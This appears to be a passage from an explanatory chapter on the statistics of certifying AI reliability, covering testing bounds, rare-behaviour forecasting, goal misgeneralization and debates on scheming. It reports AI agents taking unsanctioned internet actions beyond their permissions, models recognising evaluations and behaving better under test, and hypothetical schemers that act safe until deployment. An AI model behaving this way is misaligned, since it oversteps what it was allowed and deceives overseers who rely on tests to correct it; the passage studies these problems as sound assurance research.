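The project's targets were far from the failure rates that aviation usually demands. The transcription system was supposed to get no more than 10% of words wrong, and the damage detector was supposed to be 95% accurate. Galibert and colleagues ask what 95% accuracy means in practice and how the other 5% is distributed. The detector may be useful if the damage it misses is mostly shallow dents, but dangerous if the same number of errors includes most of the lightning strikes. No bound on the average error could distinguish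 these two cases.

The researchers had more trouble with the data than with the bounds. More than fifteen factors affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them, so experts had to interpret the results. A certificate has the same weakness because it relies on an assumption about how the data were sampled. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with simulations, statistical tests and detailed analysis of errors, especially where even a small error margin is unacceptable.

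None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the agency's first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence for aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present. Comments on that draft were due by 12 August.

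For now, EASA mostly avoids the hardest version of the problem. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's position that it will initially accept no machine-learning component at assurance levels A or B, the two highest, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The American regulator has also begun with low stakes. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. This caution is sensible, because testing would not have justified going much further, as a short calculation shows.

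### Three million trials for one in a million

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the earlier sections' held-out bound for an error-free model, with $\delta = 0.05$. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If she allows for one failure, she needs about 4.7 million trials.

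| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The developer's chances of passing are also lower than these numbers suggest. A system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it passes 22% of the time. Even a system ten times better than required fails about one test in four. A developer who expects to pass therefore has to build a system far more reliable than the limit requires, and still pay for the trials.

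The failures also have to be recognizable. No team of people will read three million chatbot answers, so the developer will probably use a judge model like the ones in the previous section. If the judge recognizes only a share $s$ of the harmful answers and finds no failures in $n$ trials, the limit on the rate of *recognized* failures is $3/n$, but the limit on the rate of all failures is $3/(sn)$. A judge that misses a third of the harmful answers therefore raises the required number of trials from 3 million to 4.5 million. False alarms add even more work than the extra trials. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, someone has to check about 30,000 of the original 3 million. The share $s$ also has to be estimated from labeled examples, and if the judge never recognizes one kind of harm, no number of trials will reveal it.

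### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

By this arithmetic, testing to aviation's billion-hour target is impractical. Three billion failure-free hours would take about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this point about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered the obvious ways around it, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between bugs as programmers fix them. They concluded that these models don't reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount.

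Another approach was redundancy. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in a thousand messages and that a judge lets through one harmful answer in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches the user once in a million messages, and testing each component takes only a few thousand trials. But that figure depends heavily on independence. If a tenth of the chatbot's failures are of a kind that the judge never recognizes, the combined rate is at least one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Such an overlap is quite plausible when both models learned from similar text.

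The developer could test for independence by collecting the chatbot's actual failures and checking whether the judge catches them. To show that the judge misses fewer than one in a thousand, she needs it to catch about 3,000 failures without missing any. Since the chatbot fails once in a thousand messages, finding that many failures takes about three million messages, which is the number of trials she was trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli object to redundant software for the same reason. Engineers can't assume independence at the level they need, and measuring it takes as many trials as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson had already shown in 1986 that the assumption can fail. They compared 27 versions of a program that different programmers had written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

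Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the side of belief. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, in the sense that every value of $p$ seems equally likely to her, and then sees $n$ clean trials, should assign a probability to the next $m$ trials being clean too:

$$\Pr[\text{next } m \text{ clean} \mid n \text{ clean}] = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

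When $m = n$, this probability is about one half. Three million clean trials support a 95% limit of one in a million, but they also leave an even chance of at least one failure in the next three million. A company that releases a chatbot to ten times as many users as it had in testing should, on this evidence alone, expect about a 90% chance of a failure it never saw in testing.

An assessor can be more confident after testing if she starts with a favorable opinion, for example because the developer has a good record or someone has proved part of the design correct. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a modest amount of testing barely changes a strong opinion, so she held most of her final confidence before the tests and has to justify it without them. A development process or a track record can add some confidence but rarely supports a claim as precise as one failure in a billion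 hours, and a proof depends on its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby explained that this is why classical assurance also relied on understanding the design. The same difficulty is the strongest practical reason for wanting a causal explanation of a trained network, even if that explanation never produces a failure rate.

The requirement becomes more extreme for a language model with many users. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative threshold of a 10⁻⁷ probability per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If a chatbot answers 100 million messages a day, meeting that threshold requires an average probability per message below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Showing this directly would take about 10¹⁸ trials without a failure. Nearly all harmful answers fall far short of causing such an event, so a real safety case would divide the path to harm into steps and bound the probability of each.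 This helps only if the developer can justify the probability of each step given the ones before it, which is the independence problem again.

### Bounds from repeated answers

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can give the same model the same prompt as often as she likes. For a fixed prompt $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. To bound $p(x)$, she draws $n$ answers, has them checked, and applies the rule of three if none is harmful. The sampling assumption is much easier to defend here than in the earlier examples, because the software's random-number generator produces the draws. The resulting bound is *sound*, meaning that it holds with the stated probability and doesn't rely on approximations about how the network works.

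However, a bound on $p(x)$ applies to only one prompt, one version of the model, and one setting of the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Adding a polite phrase creates a new prompt with its own unknown probability.

To cover a list of $k$ prompts at once, the developer has to allow for an unlucky sample on any of them, which she can do by dividing $\delta$ by $k$. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence overall, the numerator rises from 3 to $\ln(1000/0.05)$, about 10. Bounding each prompt's rate of harmful answers at one in a thousand then takes about 10,000 answers per prompt, or 10 million in all. This may be worthwhile for a short list of messages that would be especially dangerous to answer, such as direct requests for a pathogen's synthesis route, although the result doesn't apply to rephrasings that aren't on the list.

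If she wants a bound on the average over users, she should instead draw many different prompts from the deployment distribution and sample one answer to each. Repeating a prompt gives her more information about that prompt but little about the rest. Ten thousand answers to ten prompts could all be harmless while 5% of the other prompts reliably produce harmful answers. The chance that ten random prompts include none of these is 60%. With 10,000 different prompts, the chance is practically zero.

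The two bounds are relevant to different safety questions. The average failure rate over ordinary users may be tiny even if one prompt always causes the failure, because hardly anyone sends it. That average is irrelevant for an attacker who has found the prompt and shared it online. By sampling, a developer can estimate the failure rate on each prompt she has thought of and the average over a population she can sample, but not the failure rate on the attacker's future prompts, which belong to neither group.

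She could reduce the number of draws by sampling from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, and then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can estimate very small probabilities with few samples, but the estimate is reliable only if the altered model also explores the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. If it practically never produces one of those kinds, a finite sample will look clean and the estimate will be too low. (A later section covers methods that estimate rare outputs from a small network's internals.)

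### Forecasting the worst query

When a test finds no failures, the result leaves out useful information about how likely each prompt was to cause one. Two prompts may both produce only harmless answers during testing, even though the probability of a harmful answer is one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developer tested.

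They call the probability that a query produces a given behavior the query's *elicitation probability*, which is the $p(x)$ of the previous calculation. If the behavior is a specific piece of text, the developer can supply the text and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. This takes very little computation even when the probability is one in a billion, because she doesn't have to wait for the model to write the text. If the behavior could take many forms, she has to estimate the probability by drawing answers repeatedly, which is slower.

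The forecast concerns the largest elicitation probabilities, since these come from the queries most likely to cause trouble. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records, shows that the largest values in many kinds of random sample follow one of a few simple patterns. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score,

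$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and rank the queries by it. High scores mean high probabilities. They then plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. In the upper tail the points lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the highest scores and extend it to a share of one in $N$, where $N$ is the number of queries expected after release. Working backward from the score gives a forecast for the worst of those $N$ queries. In terms of $p$, the straight line means that $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

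For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the tenth worst 10⁻⁹. Moving from the worst one in a hundred queries to the worst one in a thousand therefore multiplies the exponent by 6/9, or two thirds. The developer expects a million queries, which is three more tenfold steps, so the forecast exponent is $6 \times (2/3)^3 \approx 1.8$. The worst query among a million should therefore produce the harmful behavior about 1.7% of the time. If each query gets one answer, the forecast probabilities for all million queries add up to roughly a one in ten chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

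The rule of three gives a less useful result. If the developer had drawn one answer to each of the 1,000 queries and found none harmful, she could only have bounded the average rate of harmful answers at 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts against much larger samples of queries. The behaviors they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. The largest observed probabilities of these behaviors grew predictably with the number of queries, and the forecasts could predict the behaviors' emergence across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. A developer could use a test of a thousand queries to anticipate problems among a million. This is an advance for teams deciding whether to add safeguards before a release, because they can anticipate failures that would not appear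 in an ordinary test.

But unlike a certificate, a forecast comes with no guarantee that the true value is below it with 95% probability. It is also sensitive to small differences in the tail. If the tenth-worst query in the example had a probability of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the same calculation would forecast 0.3% for the worst query in a million instead of 1.7%. Fitting a line to more than two points makes the forecast less erratic, but it is still an extrapolation.

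It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose one user in 100,000 writes in an unusual style that happens to defeat the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including one from such a user, so the line would almost certainly be fitted only to other people's queries. A million queries after release would include about ten. Attackers can also change the distribution suddenly, as with the judges, by publishing a method that works. The extreme-value step extends the tail of the distribution that the developer sampled, so it can't account for a group of queries with a different tail.

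### Ten runs in 122

Developers and governments often have far fewer trials than this for AI agents, which act through software tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that the agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in its 2026 tests.

The observed rate is 8.2%, or 10 failures in 122 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of rates for which 10 failures would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low, runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. An assessor who needs only an upper limit can use the one-sided 95% bound of 13.5%. Even with no failures, 122 runs would have been too few for her to certify a rate below 2.4%.

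This interval assumes that the runs were independent. Agent tests often repeat the same task several times, and repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together. If the 122 runs had been about ten attempts at each of a dozen tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, they would have provided about as much evidence as 22 independent runs. The interval would be more than twice as wide. An assessor should ask how many distinct tasks produced the ten incidents before using the interval.

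Even the correct interval applies only to the models, tasks, instructions, tools, run lengths, and internet access used in the test. Each of these can change the rate. An agent with no connection can't act on the live internet, and one that works for a week has more opportunities than one that stops after an hour. If the evaluators chose tasks likely to lead an agent to overstep, the rate in ordinary office work may be much lower. It could also be higher if companies give agents broader permissions than the evaluators did. The count shows that this kind of failure was common under the test conditions. To turn it into a rate for customers, an assessor would need to know how often customers create similar conditions.

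### When the model recognizes the test

All these methods assume that a system responds to a test input as it would to the same kind of input in use. There is no reason to doubt this for a landing-guidance network. But language models are trained on a lot of text about AI testing, and some can detect when a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers had models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both sources, across 61 data sets. They scored the answers with the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, scored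 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agent tasks than on chats. These figures are more than a year old, and much more capable models have come out since, so current models may score higher than 0.83.

The ability matters only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let $q$ be the probability that it takes a test for a test, and $f$ the probability that it mistakes real use for one. Let its failure rate be $r_1$ when it suspects a test and $r_0$ when it doesn't. Then

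$$R_{\text{test}} = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0, \qquad R_{\text{deployment}} = f\,r_1 + (1-f)\,r_0.$$

In the worst case, the model never fails when it suspects a test, so $r_1 = 0$ and the failure rate in use is $(1-f)/(1-q)$ times the rate in testing. An AUC of 0.83 is consistent with $q = 0.75$ and $f = 0.25$, which makes the factor 3. A developer could compensate by tripling the number of trials. If the model recognized 99% of tests and mistook 1% of real use for tests, the factor would be 99. With perfect recognition, a model could pass any number of tests and still fail constantly in use. A larger sample would only make the estimate of $R_{\text{test}}$ more precise, and $R_{\text{test}}$ would still be lower than the failure rate in use.

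Some evidence suggests that real models do behave differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025, stated that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This counts only suspicions that the model put into words. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing tests and found that misaligned behavior increased in some cases. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But the suppression may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so the increase doesn't directly give the ratio of $r_0$ to $r_1$.

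Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations and working tools. This reduces $q$, but they can't easily confirm by how much, because a model can recognize a test without its output mentioning it. Reviewing a random sample of real traffic after release avoids this problem because the sample comes from the deployment distribution, so the rule of three applies to the system as people use it. But any failure the reviewers find has already happened to someone. A company can limit the damage by starting with a small group of users, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if it has seen no failures so far, there is about an even chance that the first will occur by the time the total number of uses doubles.

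## An agent that learned the wrong goal while passing every training test

A system can behave differently after release even if it never recognized a test, because it may have learned a rule that scores perfectly in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

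### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The agent practiced on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

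This is *goal misgeneralization*, a term that Langosco and colleagues took from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If the agent had instead forgotten how to jump once the coin had moved, that would be a capability failure, which is usually less worrying because an incompetent system can only do harm by accident. The CoinRun agent received correct feedback on every training level, so a faulty reward did not cause the failure.

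The raw scores can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because the coin often lies in its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A character that made random rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from surviving longer. Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so seeing the coin had barely helped it.

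"Move right" is only a hypothesis about what the agent learned, since it might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the *critic*, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of one system had learned different substitutes for the coin. An assessor who describes a system's goal is summarizing its behavior in the tests she has run, and another test could distinguish between goals that fit that behavior equally well.

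In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins wherever they were. Going by the 59% above, an agent that always went right would miss the coin in at most about 41% of the randomized levels. When 2% of levels are randomized, that is at most about 0.8% of all training levels. This difference in reward was enough to change the agent's behavior, but it would barely affect a certificate.

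A developer can't assume that a little variety in training will be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A developer also has to know what to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in almost everything except the position of the coin.

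### Why no bound could have warned the developer

Suppose that $h$ and $h'$ are two models, and let $A$ be the set of inputs on which they give different answers. Outside $A$ they are right together or wrong together. Their risks can therefore differ by no more than the probability of landing in $A$:

$$|R_D(h) - R_D(h')| \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim D}[x \in A].$$

If the training distribution $D$ assigns $A$ zero probability, the two risks are equal, so any valid upper bound on one also holds for the other. But if every input after release falls in $A$, one model could be right every time and the other wrong every time.

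The same argument applies to an agent's whole episodes. Two policies (rules for choosing actions) that act alike in every situation that arises in training produce the same episodes and collect the same rewards. "Go right" and "get the coin" fit this description almost exactly as long as the coin is at the end of the level.

More data from $D$ can't distinguish the two models, because they agree on the new examples too. A held-out bound can't either, since both models make the same errors on any sample from $D$. A PAC-Bayes bound may differ between them if one takes more bits to describe, but both values limit the same risk on $D$. The theorem behind the bound doesn't establish whether a shorter description is a reason to trust a model outside $D$.

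This matters nearly as much when a situation is rare in $D$ as when $D$ misses it completely. If a model fails on every input in a region with a training probability of 1 in 10,000, those failures add 0.01 percentage points to the training risk. But if half of the inputs after release come from that region, the error rate in use is at least 50%.

Testing on $D$ is unlikely to reveal the problem. A test of 10,000 random examples has a 37% chance of including none from the region, and if it includes one, the developer sees a single error in 10,000, which most developers would consider a very good result.

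Shah and colleagues trained an agent that failed in roughly this way. It moved around a grid, collecting apples for reward and avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields to destroy the monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting the now useless shields, so it collected fewer apples. The training data could distinguish the two goals, since the agent had earned reward for some apples and never for a shield. But in 25 steps, a preference for shields reduced its reward too little for training to correct it. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved correctly. The distribution shift came from the agent's own success in destroying the monsters, so freezing the environment after training would not have prevented it.

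### Two repairs and what they cost

Learning theorists have two standard ways to carry a guarantee from $D$ to a deployment distribution $Q$. One uses the *density ratio* $w(x)$, which is how many times more often an input occurs in $Q$ than in $D$. If the correct answers stay the same and the ratio never exceeds some number $W$, then

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[w(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h \text{ errs on } x\}\big] \;\le\; W \cdot R_D(h).$$

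In the example above, the region's share of inputs rises from 1 in 10,000 in training to 1 in 2 in deployment. If the inputs inside it keep their relative frequencies, $W$ is 5,000. A training risk of 0.01% then guarantees an error rate in use of at most 50%, which is the failing model's actual error rate. The bound is therefore tight, but guaranteeing a low error rate in use requires a very low training risk. The table shows what a developer who tests only on $D$ needs to guarantee an error rate in use of at most 1% when half of all deployment inputs come from the region. The last column applies the rule of three.

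| Region's share of training distribution | $W$ | Training risk she must certify | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1% | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |
| none | infinite | cannot be done | cannot be done |

If she could draw labeled examples from $Q$, 300 would be enough in every row. The density ratio is useful when deployment labels are unavailable or very expensive and she has good reason to believe a particular value of $W$. To estimate it, she needs at least unlabeled inputs from $Q$, and the most important inputs are those that hardly appear in her training data.

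CoinRun belongs in the last row, and so do some safety tests for language models. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests that describe a dilemma in a few sentences and ask the model to choose an action. An agent at work instead receives a stream of e-mails, files and chat messages, and has to infer from them that there is a dilemma. Since such streams never occur in the questionnaire, no finite $W$ connects the questionnaire score to the agent's behavior.

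The other repair doesn't need a density ratio. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a set $H$ of models that training could produce. For every $h$ in $H$,

$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_D(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest change, between $D$ and $Q$, in how often any two models in $H$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error on the two distributions, $R_D(g) + R_Q(g)$, that any single model $g$ in $H$ achieves.

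The proof uses the model $g$ with the smallest total. Whenever $h$ errs on a deployment input, either $g$ also errs or the two disagree. They disagree on $Q$ at most $\Delta$ more often than on $D$, and whenever they disagree on $D$, at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

A developer can estimate $\Delta$ from unlabeled inputs, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require the correct answers. For neural networks, $\Delta$ is usually too large for the bound to be useful. If $H$ contains one model that goes for the coin and another that goes right, they agree throughout $D$ but can disagree on nearly every level in $Q$. Then $\Delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. Very flexible networks make this worse because they can represent more such pairs.

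The bound includes $\lambda$ because correct answers can change while inputs stay the same. Suppose a company reverses its policy, so that it forbids every request it used to allow and allows every request it used to forbid. The inputs haven't changed, so $\Delta$ is zero, and the old model's training risk may be zero too, but the model is now wrong every time. Any model that is right about a request under one policy is wrong about it under the other, so $\lambda$ is 1. Without labels from deployment, the developer can't measure $\lambda$ and has to assume that one model in $H$ does well on both distributions. If she had those labels, she could use them in a held-out bound for her own model and wouldn't need the other terms. Ben-David and colleagues' bound has been more useful for designing training methods than it could be as a certificate.

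Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, claim to have solved CoinRun without any reward from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm compared footage from 50 of the new levels with the training data and proposed two possible goals, reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. A person looked at a picture of each and picked the coin. After further practice on the new levels, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of them, up from 59.13%. This is a real improvement, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also used unlabeled data from the new levels and one label from a person, the same kinds of information that the two bounds require. A version that pursued both goals at once, without the person's choice, reached 65.42%.

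### A hundred language models with the same score

Underspecification is easy to see in games, but it isn't limited to them. Many models fit the training distribution, and chance and the training method's tendencies determine which one the developer gets.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much chance alone affects the way a model generalizes. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the label.

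On 9,815 fresh examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A held-out bound at 99% confidence would certify an error rate of at most about 16.7% for the best copy and 17.9% for the worst. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

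Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best copies did poorly. For an assessor, the spread is more troubling, because evidence from one copy doesn't transfer to another. She could test one copy thoroughly on the shortcut-breaking sentences, accept it, retrain with a different random seed, and release a model that fails on all of them even though its ordinary test score is unchanged.

Two randomly chosen copies gave the same label on the training distribution 93.1% of the time, so this case is close to the exact one in the proof but doesn't fully match it. The difference between the copies also wasn't just noise in the test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate low-error regions of the space of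 possible weights. A researcher who examines the weights can therefore find a distinction that the ordinary test score doesn't show.

BERT is small and old by current standards. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a clearer failure in more recent models by controlling which policies training could select. They began with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Half of the prompts started with the label "Distribution: A" and half with "Distribution: B", but the questions that followed were identical.

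They fine-tuned the model to imitate two characters equally. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse. The model introduced itself as Alice or Bob about equally often. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model took on the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

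A developer who looked only at A would report a large improvement, but if users sent equal numbers of A and B questions, overall accuracy would have fallen from 40% to about 32%. Training had changed which policy the model expressed. The model hadn't forgotten any science, because the questions were the same.

The same thing happened with 20 policies, each answering on three of six labels and refusing on the rest. After the researchers trained it on labels A, D and F, the model followed the one policy that answered on all three, and its accuracy on the other labels dropped to zero. The researchers also repeated the two-character experiment with other models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and got the same result.

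Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is artificial. They put the bad policies into the model themselves, and no policy in the mixture answered everything. The experiments show that rewarding a model on one distribution can destroy its performance on another without any loss of ability, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training produces such mixtures.

### "Safe" and "safe until deployment"

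Since scores can't separate models that agree in training, something else has to break the tie. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that any learner that makes useful predictions must bring a preference with it. They illustrate the problem with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where counting starts again from 0 after 18. A learner sees that an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess

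$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad\text{which gives } f_1(0) = 0.$$

But the following function fits all three observations just as well:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11), \qquad\text{which gives } f_2(0) = 9.$$

About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. A learner that treats them all as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the fourth observation from the first three. Past experience with similar problems can't justify a preference either, because learning from those problems involves the same gap.

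The equivalent for safety is a pair of rules, "behave safely" and "behave safely until deployment". Every record of good behavior before deployment fits both rules, so collecting more of these records doesn't help determine which one the agent learned.

Ebtekar and colleagues favor shorter programs. Solomonoff induction, a method that no computer can fully carry out, gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. This favors the ordinary reading of the safety record, that the agent is safe, over the reading that it is safe only until deployment, because the exception takes extra bits to write down. If it takes 20 bits, the odds are about a million to one in favor of the ordinary reading. The training record can't change these odds, since both readings predict it perfectly.

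The number of bits the exception takes depends on what information the learner already has. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that no description language is neutral, and they propose measuring length relative to all the information available to the learner. This definition is sensible, but it weakens the reassurance. A language model trained on thousands of discussions of training, testing and release already has a concept of deployment. Referring to that concept might take only a few bits, and at five bits the odds against the exception are just 32 to one.

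Barzdukas and colleagues showed that a model can hold such a rule through repeated training. They labeled questions with years and fine-tuned a model on a mixture of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions made the model favor the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions made it favor the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout. A developer who kept updating the model on last year's tasks would have seen it succeed each time without learning whether it would work the next year. But the mixture again lacked a policy that answered questions from every year, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would select that simpler rule if it were available.

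CoinRun raises a different problem for the appeal to simplicity. "Go right" is a rival to the intended rule, not a version of it with an exception added, and it is probably simpler because an agent can follow it without recognizing coins. Langosco and colleagues expected that agents would often learn substitutes because they are easier to learn than the intended goal. A preference for short programs helps against strange exceptions, but it can favor the wrong goal when the intended one is more complicated than something that correlates with it.

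It is also unclear how closely real training follows the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues cite some evidence that neural networks favor functions with short descriptions, but say it remains to be seen whether this extends to all short programs and to practical training methods. Their own guarantee limits a learner's total loss over a whole sequence of predictions without specifying when the loss occurs, so an error on the first day of deployment counts the same as one in the first minute of training.

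### Does training favor deceptive policies?

The ambiguity matters most for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Joe Carlsmith calls schemers in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). By the argument above, no bound on training risk distinguishes a perfect schemer from a model whose goal is to do its job. The dispute is about which of them training is more likely to produce.

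One of Carlsmith's reasons for concern is a counting argument. A model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training without scheming, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to do well in training and avoid being changed. Many more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore fit the training data. Carlsmith is tentative about this argument. He takes it to mean that scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it, and he put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

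Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks almost never generalize. Most functions that fit a training set give wrong answers on new inputs, as in the 288 quintillion example, yet trained networks routinely generalize. Belrose and Pope therefore see no reason to trust equal counting for goals, and they consider spontaneous scheming very unlikely.

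This is a strong objection to counting functions or goals as if all were equally likely. Defenders of the argument, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, answered that one should count settings of a network's parameters instead. Many settings can produce the same function, and disproportionately many seem to produce simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and others that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. If one counts parameter settings, one would expect networks to generalize, so Belrose and Pope's comparison no longer refutes counting in general.

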